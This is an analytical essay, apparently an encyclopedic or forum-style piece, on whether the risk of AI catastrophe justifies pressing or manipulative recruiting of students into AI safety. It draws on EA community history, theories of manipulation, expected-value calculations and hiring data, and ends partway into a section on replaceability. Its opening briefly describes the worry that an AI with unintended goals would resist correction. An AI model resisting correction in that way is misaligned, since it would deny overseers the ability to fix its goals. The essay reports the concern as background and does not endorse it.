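# Whether the Stakes of AI Catastrophe Justify High-Intensity Recruiting

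## High-intensity recruiting and how it became an issue in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research, policy or advocacy. People in the field work on safety teams at AI companies and in universities, government institutes and small non-profits. Many of them fear an AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome in which AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. They argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, but nobody yet has a dependable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend, or to check which goals it has. A system with other goals would, in their view, have reason to resist correction, and a capable enough one might succeed. People in the field disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but even those who put the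 chance at a few per cent tend to want more people working to prevent it, so they recruit.

High-intensity recruiting is a sustained effort to bring particular people into AI safety. It ranges from open and energetic to manipulative, and people disagree about how far along that range a recruiter may go given the size of the danger.

Much of this recruiting has run through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Global health and farm animal welfare had their own movements before EA took them up. AI safety developed more within EA, as one commenter on Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) pointed out, so its early workforce overlapped heavily with EA's membership. Student groups became a main recruiting channel. A newcomer typically joins an introductory "fellowship", a reading and discussion course of about eight weeks, and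 then goes on to conferences and to retreats, where a few dozen people spend several days together talking about ideas and careers.

Three months after getting involved as a first-year student, Banerjee, a former president of the group at Columbia University, flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Banerjee came home convinced that AI safety mattered most and soon took over the Columbia group. In an account Banerjee admits is exaggerated, the course moves from effective charities to animals, human extinction and finally AI, and participants are then sent to the next event.

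### Three bands

"Open" recruiting can be very energetic, but it hides nothing. The recruiter asks a person directly to consider the work, explains why, and gives a frank estimate of the danger, even when the number is alarming. This can still put people off. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), Theo Hawking describes arriving at university already interested in EA and recoiling from the local group because it advertised walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice. The group concealed nothing, but it seemed to Hawking to be trying too hard.

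"Pressing" recruiting adds pressure that does not come from the arguments. A recruiter might send a fourth message after three go unanswered, keep mentioning how little time is left, or invite the person to a retreat where nearly everyone already holds the view. Some organisers have openly recommended such retreats. *University Groups Should Do More Retreats* (tlevin, 2022) argued that they should be a top priority for student groups because they change what people decide to do with their lives. Several people had told tlevin that they already half accepted EA's priorities but acted on them only after a retreat. tlevin withdrew most of the argument in August 2023.

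Recruiting is "manipulative" when it depends on the person missing something or giving in to pressure. For example, the hosts of a discussion evening might hide that they want converts to AI safety, or a recruiter might leave out a strong objection they know about or cite a deadline that does not exist. Almost nobody defends such tactics in print, and the evidence that recruiters use them is thin. Hawking reports that organisers read from prepared scripts and logged details of conversations in a contact database without asking. Hawking also quotes one organiser who admitted that, if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. This anonymous remark about a hypothetical, passed on by a critic, is decent evidence that the temptation exists but no evidence that organisers act on it.

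### What manipulation is

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; substantially revised March 2026) starts with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and tries other means. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, play up one of her fears, warn that her friends will scorn her, or get her to doubt her own judgement. These tactics all sound like manipulation, but it is much harder to say what they have in common.

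Defining manipulation strictly as influence that bypasses reason would cover subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps deliberating through all of them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a milder version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. That covers misdirection but not guilt trips, because people notice them. Counting any non-rational influence is too broad, since it would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

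Trickery accounts do better with tactics that mislead. They hold that a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, attention fixed on the wrong thing, or an emotion that does not suit the facts. Theorists disagree about whether to judge what is faulty by the influencer's beliefs or by the facts, and this matters a good deal for AI safety. Suppose a recruiter frightens a student by sincerely putting the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, when a fair reading of the evidence would give 1 per cent (both numbers are invented). The recruiter has made a mistake but manipulated nobody if the test is what the recruiter believes, but may well have manipulated the student unintentionally if the test is the facts.

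Pressure accounts cover nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, none of which requires deceit. The manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, but one too mild to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient declines a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with him.

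The obvious fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow did something close to this in 1978, defining it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. But such a definition doesn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle has more recently proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure produces a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), likewise holds that no definition captures all of it, though he thinks it often amounts to treating people as "tools or fools". His working definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

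For recruiting, manipulation can be defined simply as influence that works by trickery or pressure rather than by giving a person reasons they can weigh. Trickery gives the person misleading material to reason from, and pressure makes it harder for them to act on their conclusions. This definition leaves open whether manipulation is ever justified. Sunstein recommends defining manipulation before judging it, and allows that someone might rightly manipulate a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health. If manipulation were wrong by definition, it would be pointless to ask whether an AI catastrophe is a large enough evil to excuse it.

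The definition also roughly separates pressing recruiting from manipulative recruiting, because some pressure comes with relevant information. If applications to a research programme really do close on Friday, a recruiter who says so hurries the student but also gives them a fact they would want to know. The student, however, learns nothing about which career is better when the recruiter turns cold at any mention of medicine.

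Retreats are close to the line between pressing people and manipulating them. Banerjee describes five days of confident argument on a subject that newcomers knew little about, with no time to go away and read the other side, and with social approval for those who came to agree. Still, nobody has to lie at such an event, and the participants chose to attend, so on its face this is pressing. Whether it is also manipulation depends largely on why the organisers chose the format. A weekend away is a sensible way to make time for long conversations. But if the organisers chose it because tired people among new friends argue back less, they are using the setting to persuade people when they should be using reasons. Organisers who never thought about this may also count as manipulators on Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. He defines a manipulator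 as someone who disregards whether a method reveals reasons to the other person, and that would include a fair amount of well-meant event planning.

The other hard case is a current practice. *College students you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026) recommends online introductory courses in the months before university starts. Yale's group ran one in 2025, and Harvard, Brown and MIT are among those now testing the model. According to the post, it works best with incoming first-years who are eager to make friends and have no ties yet to other clubs. This looks manipulative on Rudinow's definition, since wanting friends is the sort of weakness a manipulator would exploit. Most student clubs recruit new arrivals for the same reason, but that is only a partial excuse. As Noggle remarks about influence generally, passengers on a crowded train will bump into one another, but that does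 not entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door. Still, a student who signs up for a course on EA and gets one has not been tricked. The recruiting is shrewdly timed but open, unless students would lose their friends by disagreeing. In that case the group is practising emotional blackmail, whatever its members intend.

### An organiser and a student

In a hypothetical case, an unusually gifted second-year mathematics student plans a career in medical statistics. The student has finished an introductory EA course and found the case for AI safety interesting, but is unsure about it. The organiser of the university's EA group thinks that there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years, and that this student could do first-rate research towards preventing one. Applications for a summer research programme in AI safety close in six weeks. How hard should the organiser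 try to recruit the student?

In open recruiting, the organiser would ask the student outright to apply, give the 10 per cent figure, say that many informed people put it far lower, and wait for an answer. A pressing organiser would write every few days, dwell on how few years may be left, and offer a free place on a retreat with people who have already changed course. A manipulative one would say that applications close on Friday, withhold the best objection to the 10 per cent figure, and present the conversation as neutral careers advice.

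The student already plans to work in medical statistics, which saves lives, so what they would add to AI safety has to be weighed against what medicine would lose. The organiser may also have a personal stake. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports and partly funds EA groups, used to judge its community-building grants mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to promising jobs. hbesceli managed those grants from 2018 to 2021 and now considers the method a mistake. An organiser whose grant is judged this way has a financial interest in the student's decision, and a student who doesn't know this is missing a relevant fact.

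### From growth to dispute, 2021–2026

The dispute over recruiting developed as student groups expanded quickly. In 2021, CEA's *A huge opportunity for impact* urged people to take paid jobs building EA groups at leading universities. It included an endorsement from Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who had directed tens of millions of dollars to building the movement. Zabel thought these universities might be the best place in the world to recruit, because they bring together talented people at the "critical age for taking on new values and career plans".

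CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* estimates that about 970 people started an introductory or similar course in the third quarter of 2021, up from 184 in the same quarter of 2020, though CEA cautioned that some of the rise came from better tracking. CEA was concentrating on 17 universities, chosen mainly for the expected influence of their average graduate. By then, 13 of them had at least one paid organiser, up from 6 a year earlier.

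*Growth and engagement in EA groups*, CEA's report on a census of December 2022, counted 309 active groups, 150 of them at universities, and found that the number of university groups had roughly doubled in two years. The number of members whom groups reported as having spent at least 100 hours on EA material and taken some significant step as a result rose from 864 in 2020 to 2,078 in 2022. Part of that rise came from more groups answering, but the median per group also rose, from 2 to 6. In autumn 2022, CEA's training programme for new university groups took in 63 groups and paid stipends to 104 of their 112 organisers. CEA's *Retrospective* on the programme treated the number of highly engaged members those organisers had produced as a sign of success. These figures cover EA as a whole and do not show how many of the students went into AI safety or how hard anyone pressed them.

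Some of the criticism came from people close to EA. Hawking argued in 2022 that the new methods were driving away the people EA most needed. The same year, four community builders published *We need more discussion and clarity on how university groups*, a deliberately sceptical look at CEA's case for recruiting at top universities. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor, collapsed. Funding for groups shrank, and CEA became more selective about which organisers it backed. Banerjee complained in the 2023 essay that student groups had turned into factories for AI safety converts, and tlevin cited the essay when withdrawing the case for retreats. The commenter who had called AI safety homegrown proposed separating it from EA, arguing that it was now big enough to have its own movement.

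The argument over growth resumed in 2026, once EA was growing again. In February CEA announced that it had beaten its growth targets for the previous year and meant to speed up further, though it granted that growth carries risks. Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, had risen from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, and the number of highly engaged members in CEA's pilot programme for universities had risen from 36 to 84. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* set a more modest goal for 2026, 10 to 15 per cent growth at each level of engagement, to leave time to build firmer foundations. hbesceli, who had left a second job at CEA in March, replied in May that the pursuit of growth was itself steering EA away from open inquiry. hbesceli also suggested that it would be more honest for those who value EA's growth mainly as a way of moving people into fields such as AI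 safety to recruit for those fields directly.

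## The argument from stakes

The case for pressing people hard to join AI safety starts from how much could be lost. Hardly anyone has published the whole of it, but claims that different people defend separately fit together like this:

1. An AI catastrophe is likely enough to matter.
2. More capable people working on AI safety would make it less likely.
3. High-intensity recruiting produces more such people.
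4. The costs of recruiting this way are small beside the benefit.
5. The right act is the one with the best expected results.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should press talented people hard, and should manipulate them wherever that works better than honesty. The last claim is consequentialism. Without it, the other four would show only that hard recruiting does good, not that recruiters may do it. Someone who believes in constraints, moral rules against treating people in certain ways even for a better result, can accept the other four and still refuse to lie to a student.

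An organiser who only makes open invitations will still bring some people in. Intense recruiting therefore adds only the people who join under pressure but would have turned down an open invitation, and they may be a small share of those who join.

### Who defends what

The most ambitious published recruiting plan came from a behavioural scientist on EA's online forum, who wanted to draw researchers away from making AI more capable until most of the world's AI research was safety research. Under the plan, behavioural scientists would study "practical persuasion", including through randomised trials of what works, and marketing specialists would make safety work prestigious, possibly by wining and dining AI researchers, so far as effective altruists felt comfortable with that. The plan does not recommend deceit, but a trial that counts only converts will favour flattery over better arguments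 if flattery converts more people. One critic replied that several prominent AI researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced, and that others might find an organised campaign of one-to-one conversations ethically objectionable.

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda, who works on AI safety, argues that recruiters should drop the moral philosophy and lead with two factual claims. The first is that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within the speaker's lifetime, and the second is that pandemics, chiefly engineered ones, have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of extinction or of something comparably bad and permanent.) The pitch is meant for a conversation of ten minutes or more with someone who is interested, spent mostly on the points where that person disagrees.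 Nanda thinks newcomers are right to be sceptical, but that it would be unreasonable of them to dismiss the claims without a few hours' reading.

This is open recruiting, but it contains a mild version of the argument from stakes. Nanda concedes that a movement built on such a pitch might think less well and miss the next great problem, but accepts that risk in introductory material because the danger from AI is so large.

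Claire Zabel, the grantmaker whose endorsement helped to launch the expansion of student groups, came to a similar view. Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, proposed recruiting people on the ground that "you and your loved ones might literally die", without first asking them to accept EA. Zabel also passed on the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's claim that a movement with many causes makes it socially awkward to argue aggressively that one of them matters far more than the others. This defends forceful argument, which still gives people reasons. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, disagreed about the content of the pitch. Koehler runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, and wants its work on AI to keep teaching EA's ways of thinking. 80,000 Hours states its aims openly in *How to use your career to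 reduce risks from AI*, which tells readers, "Your career is your best opportunity to reduce AI risk."

Some writers openly defend pressure, but mostly for purposes other than recruiting. A few want the public to attach moral stigma to working for companies that are trying to build human-level AI, which would press people to leave one job, not to take another. In the comments under *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, one reader said that fear of "a few sarcastic teenagers" was no reason to give up useful recruiting tools. Hawking, who wrote the essay, is critical of community building but grants that one person who actually works on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely think it sounds important, which is a fair reason to put effort into particular people.

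Hawking's anonymous organiser, who was tempted to use whatever moves would convert a student, comes closest to accepting the argument in full, but even this organiser didn't mention lying or setting a false deadline. In reply to the essay, a recruiter from the Global Challenges Project, which works with student groups, described having felt the same temptation. When new to EA and fervent about it, this recruiter thought everyone had to agree because so much suffering was at stake, and argued with people who didn't, with little success. So some people do reason from high stakes to heavy pressure, but the worked-out position that includes manipulation comes mainly from the critics who attribute it to recruiters.

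### How likely a catastrophe is

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, backed Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he thinks the risk from current models is low but fears a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, which might arise once AI systems start improving themselves.

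Other prominent figures have given estimates of the same order. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, and as much as 20 per cent from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The estimates refer to different outcomes. Hubinger means that everyone dies within ten years, while Amodei's phrase covers a much wider range of outcomes and gives no date.

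A broader sample comes from a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34, with answers ranging from 5 to 95. The question did not specify AI as the cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent and thought that a future in which humans were no longer in charge might still be good.

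People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, so a high median estimate among those who do is unsurprising. One critic complained that the organisers had also chosen guests partly for sharing a particular outlook, and had given them memos by its leading figures to read. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading any. Also, if a field recruits people by persuading them that the risk is high, their agreement is not new evidence that it is.

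Opinion varies more in wider groups. Surveys of AI researchers in general have produced median estimates of 2 to 5 per cent for outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one from 2022, 48 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more and 25 per cent put it at zero, though AI has advanced enormously since. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked subject experts and people with good forecasting records for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero, their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

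Given disagreement on that scale, some people object to the numbers altogether. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one, yet the public takes Hubinger's 10 per cent as an expert measurement. He is right that it isn't one. Hubinger presented it as a personal opinion, and a recruiter who quotes it to a student without saying so misleads the student. But the lack of a record doesn't justify an estimate of zero. A 1 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which most people would think worth a serious effort to prevent. A one-in-a-million chance is about 8,000 expected deaths, and many ordinary problems are worse. The claim that catastrophe is likely enough to matter holds up unless one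 is confident that the probability is near the bottom of that range, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence.

### What one recruit is worth

These probabilities get nearly all the publicity, but the case for recruiting depends on how much the field's work lowers the risk. The probability of catastrophe is only an upper limit on that reduction. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent and nobody could do anything about it, another researcher would make no difference. Nobody asked the summit's attendees how much they thought the field's work lowered the risk.

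The calculation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version for extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be ten million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives in expectation. With totals this large, almost any reduction in the risk outweighs almost anything else a person could do.

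Jurkovic's *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* applies the method to a single career. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves an expected 8,000 of the people now alive. The best global health charities spend roughly 5,000 dollars to save a life, and at that rate averting a microdoom would be worth 40 million dollars. Jurkovic offers three simple models of how many microdooms a person in the field averts.

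- With diminishing returns, each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount. If an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, one more career averts 49 microdooms.
- With steady returns, growth from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points in equal steps, and one more career averts 10.
- With very unequal talent, a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good. If a field of 350 already cuts the risk by 10 points, the median member averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, because a few people at the top pull it up.

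All three results come from assuming a total reduction in risk and dividing it among people. Ten percentage points divided among 9,650 newcomers is about 10 microdooms each, but nobody has measured the 10 points. Jurkovic calls the models "extremely naive and simple" and invites readers to change the inputs, which can change the results greatly. In the model with diminishing returns, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, so a field of 2,000 people instead of 350 would lower the estimate from 49 microdooms to about 9. The model with unequal talent describes people who already work in the field and does not directly estimate what a newcomer would add.

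Suppose, as a more cautious example with invented numbers, that 2,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The average member then lowers it by 5 in a million. A marginal recruit, meaning one additional person credited only with what would not have happened without them, probably contributes less, because someone else would have done part of the work anyway. If the recruit contributes a tenth of the average, they lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 10 million, or half a microdoom. In a population of 8 billion, that is 4,000 expected lives saved.

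In the earlier example, an organiser is recruiting a gifted mathematics student who plans a career in medical statistics. If pressing the student makes them 5 percentage points more likely to switch to AI safety than an open invitation would, then on these numbers the pressing is worth 200 lives. The argument appeals to conscientious organisers because an afternoon of awkward messages seems a very small burden for saving 200 people.

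Recruiting someone from an AI company to work on safety probably does little to slow the development of dangerous systems, as a critic of the plan to convert AI researchers explained. If progress in both kinds of research depends on proportional growth, one person noticeably enlarges the small field of safety research, but their departure makes a negligible difference to a field several orders of magnitude larger.

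### Tiny probabilities, future people and work that backfires

Five in 10 million is a very small probability, and arguments that rely on tiny chances of huge gains have a bad reputation. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Anyone who decides by multiplying the reward by the tiny chance that the stranger is honest will hand over the wallet. Hawking remarks that some presentations of existential risk look rather like this to a newcomer, whatever the truth.

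The worked example resembles Pascal's mugging less than it seems to. The recruit's share is tiny, but the recruit belongs to a group that together lowers the risk by one percentage point. Plenty of sensible behaviour has the same structure, such as voting or checking one bolt among thousands on an aircraft. Nanda notes that people want planes and bridges to be far safer than a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, and they don't need a theory of expected value to want this. The resemblance becomes strong if the whole field's effect is minute. If all 2,000 people together lowered the risk by one in a million, the expected benefit would be large only if an enormous number of future lives were at stake.

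A more ordinary worry is that the estimate may be unreliable. One commenter on Jurkovic's post cited a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He argued that people should not take such estimates literally, even when they are unbiased, because a very uncertain estimate should only slightly change what they had good reason to expect beforehand. Suppose a recruiter starts out believing that a good career saves about 10 lives, give or take a factor of 10, and thinks that the figure of 4,000 could be out by a factor of 100. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, weighting each figure by its precision gives a median of about 33 lives. The mean is higher, about 280, because there is a small chance that the recruit's work saves a very large number of lives. A consequentialist should go by the mean, but 280 is still far below 4,000, and a medical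 statistician might well save a comparable number.

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, would make the totals vastly larger. Another commenter on the same post supposed that 10^36 people might one day live in the Milky Way, and calculated that each second of an ordinary AI safety researcher's time would then save about 10^22 of them. By that estimate, a student could hardly justify studying medicine, or even taking time to sleep. The commenter took this as a reason to distrust the method, adding that most research has little influence, that someone else would often have done it later, and that its effects fade.

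The argument also works if it counts only people alive today. Nanda gives more weight to people now living and is sceptical of total utilitarianism, which values outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, but reaches the same practical conclusion as the longtermists. The 4,000 lives in the worked example are all present lives too.

Counting only present lives, the case for AI safety loses its overwhelming margin. A sceptical reader of Nanda's case assumed that cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point takes 100 billion dollars. That would save an expected 8 million present lives at 12,500 dollars each, against about 4,500 for a good malaria programme. (Counting seven generations, including the present one, brought the reader's figure down to 1,780.) Others thought 10 billion dollars would be enough, or 1,250 dollars per present life. So, depending on a guess that nobody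 has been able to check, AI safety costs either nearly three times as much per present life saved as malaria prevention or less than a third as much. Both are respectable uses of a career, but neither estimate makes it urgent to press someone to leave medicine.

A different objection is that the work might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that under certain assumptions safety measures make things worse. If AI systems are bound to fail at some point, and more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, then precautions that let developers keep building for longer will increase the eventual damage. Similarly, a climber who is certain to fall does better to fall early, from lower down. The weak point is the assumption that failure is certain. If good safety work can prevent it, the precautions make sense.

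A more mundane harm is that some safety research also makes AI systems more useful, and so speeds up their development. The usual example is training models on people's judgements of their answers. Some people also worry that emphasizing AI's power encourages reckless people to race to build it. A job guide on the blog Cold Takes warns applicants that their work "will almost certainly be useless (or harmful) according to someone". One of Nanda's critics made the same point about the two-claim pitch, arguing that a large problem is a reason to join the field only if there is a good plan for reducing it, and that many people in the field think much of their colleagues' work doesn't help.

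Doubt about whether a recruit will help or harm quickly shrinks the expected benefit. If a recruit has a 60 per cent chance of saving 4,000 lives and a 40 per cent chance of causing 4,000 deaths, the expected gain falls to 800 lives. At 50 per cent each, it falls to zero, and if harm is more likely than benefit, every successful recruiter adds to the danger. Higher stakes do not offset this, because they increase the possible harm as much as the possible good.

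### Where the stakes cancel

None of these objections defeats the argument. Someone can reasonably believe that the field lowers the risk by a percentage point and that one more recruit would save thousands of lives in expectation. But the claim that the harms of recruiting are small compared with the benefit is hard to defend once those harms include the field's own losses.

In the earlier example, 2,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million expected lives. If intense recruiting made the field 1 per cent less effective, perhaps because good people left or officials stopped listening, the loss would be 800,000 expected lives. At 4,000 lives per extra recruit, the field would need 200 more people, a tenth of its original size, to offset that loss.

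The general formula shows why. Let $V$ be the number of lives at stake and $R$ the amount by which the whole field lowers the probability of losing them. Let $N$ be the number of people in the field, $k$ the number of extra recruits that pressure brings in, $m$ the contribution of a marginal recruit as a fraction of the average, and $d$ the fraction of the field's effectiveness that pressure destroys. Then, ignoring the slight effect of that damage on the recruits' own work:

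$$\text{expected lives saved by pressing} = V R \left( \frac{k\,m}{N} - d \right)$$

The stakes, $V$ and $R$, are outside the bracket, so they multiply the gain and the loss equally. Whether pressing does the field more good than harm depends only on the terms inside the bracket. The gain equals the loss when $k = dN/m$, which is 200 in the example, whether the future holds 8 billion people or ten million billion. A recruiter who argues that too much is at stake to worry about the field's reputation is therefore mistaken, because higher stakes raise the value of a recruit and the value of the reputation by the same factor.

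Ten marginal recruits are worth one average colleague, so an organiser who wins ten students by pressing them, but drives away one average researcher in doing so, has gained nothing. Under Jurkovic's assumption that a tenth of the people do nine-tenths of the good, a typical member of that top tenth does nine times as much as the average, so replacing one who leaves would take 90 marginal recruits. But a recruiter who spots someone exceptional has found a person worth 90 marginal recruits, and $m$ is then 9 rather than a tenth. The calculation does not establish whether pressure is a good way to win such people over.

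Timing can change whether high-intensity recruiting is justified, even though the size of the stakes cannot. If the danger will peak within three years, damage to the field's reputation that takes ten years to show is easier to accept. But a short deadline also lowers the value of recruiting a second-year student, who may need most of those three years to learn the work.

Harms to the recruit fall outside the formula and do not cancel, because a miserable year or a lost vocation is as bad for the student whether 8 billion lives are at stake or none. But these harms are very small compared with 4,000 expected lives. Suppose that pressing the mathematics student would certainly succeed, but would ruin the student's life and lose the 100 lives that the student would have saved in medicine. Pressing would still save nearly 3,900 more lives than it lost. If the field lowers the risk by only one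 in a million instead of one percentage point, however, recruiting the student saves less than half a life in expectation, and the career in medicine is far better. The verdict therefore depends on $R$, which nobody has measured.

On arithmetic alone, an organiser who believes the larger figure has strong reason to protect the field, because damage to it matters more as the stakes rise. The same reasoning offers almost no grounds for protecting the student, except that an unhappy researcher does less research.

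## Whether the field is short of people

The argument from stakes assumes that adding capable people to the field would make an AI catastrophe less likely. This could be true in general but false for the people recruiters persuade, if most of them end up competing with many others for a few positions.

### How many people work in AI safety

In September 2025 an analyst estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's estimate for 2022 was 400. For the 2025 figure, the analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives growth of 21 per cent a year.

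These figures are rough. The analyst's table lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there counted about 18. It lists 25 at a Cambridge institute, but someone at the institute thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. A larger problem is that the method covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it misses people who do similar research in ordinary university departments. The true total could easily be 2,000, the number assumed in the worked example above. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs still called for a reliable count.

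Either total is tiny for a problem of this size. By comparison, Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023. Research on making AI more capable may also be growing faster than safety research, by 30 to 40 per cent a year on one commenter's rough estimate. But even a field that is far too small can be unable to take on more applicants.

### Applicants and places

MATS is a fellowship, based mainly in Berkeley and London, that pairs newer researchers with established mentors for a few months. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Screening, largely by a language model, cut them to 804. Mentors thought 189 of those good enough to rank, and 126 of them, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants, received offers. The other 63 went on a waiting list. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, but applications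 then rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

Many fellowships admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, even though some have added places. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. Pivotal, another research fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to a comment on *Should I apply to a 3-5% acceptance rate fellowship?*. The commenter guessed that the standard for the last person admitted stayed about the same. Altogether, 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

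That is more people than the entire field had in the 2025 count. Between 2022 and 2025 the field gained about 700 jobs, or about 230 a year, so at that pace about ten fellows finish for every new job. The real odds are better, because people leave jobs, some fellows complete two programmes, and the count leaves out many employers. About 80 per cent of MATS fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious and those fellows faced less competition.

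### What employers cannot find

Employers nonetheless complain of a shortage. METR, a non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed the interview in Chinese.

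AI safety organizations mostly lack experienced people. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. They said their main difficulty was finding people who care about the danger and can lead work without supervision. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the 38 leaders who responded had most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Grantmakers are also scarce, with only 30 to 60 people worldwide deciding which AI safety projects to fund. BlueDot and MATS both train people for the field, which gives them some reason to stress gaps that training could fill, but employers' advertisements suggest the same shortages.

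Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board. Research was the most common requirement, at 43 per cent, so the field still wants researchers. Among 349 leadership posts, however, more than half required management skills and fewer than 9 per cent required research skills. Almost half of the posts at the AI companies required information security skills. Most fellowships do not teach these skills. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract only a few.

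The shortage of seniors contributes to the surplus of juniors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations with no supervision to spare hire only people who can work alone, and they are usually experienced. If each senior can supervise three juniors, ten seniors can take on 30, whether 100 apply or 10,000, and an eleventh senior would raise the limit to 33.

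Policy work has the same problem. At MATS, 445 applicants chose the policy and strategy track and 17 of them got offers, while employers complained that they could not find people who understood government. The interviewees thought that much of this understanding comes only from working in or near government, so more keen students without that experience don't fill the gap.

Employers cause part of the shortage themselves. Because a bad hire does them so much harm, they rely on recommendations from people they already trust. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that a stranger who applies is "literally a random person from the internet". *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described their move into the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Recruiting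 more people like them would achieve little if employers can't recognise the good ones.

### Replaceability

In the earlier example, an organiser wants a gifted mathematics student to apply to a summer research programme. Suppose the student gets the last place and goes on to do 100 units of useful work. Without the student, the place would have gone to the first person on the waiting list, who would have done 95. The organiser has added 5 units of work to the field and drawn the student away from medical statistics.

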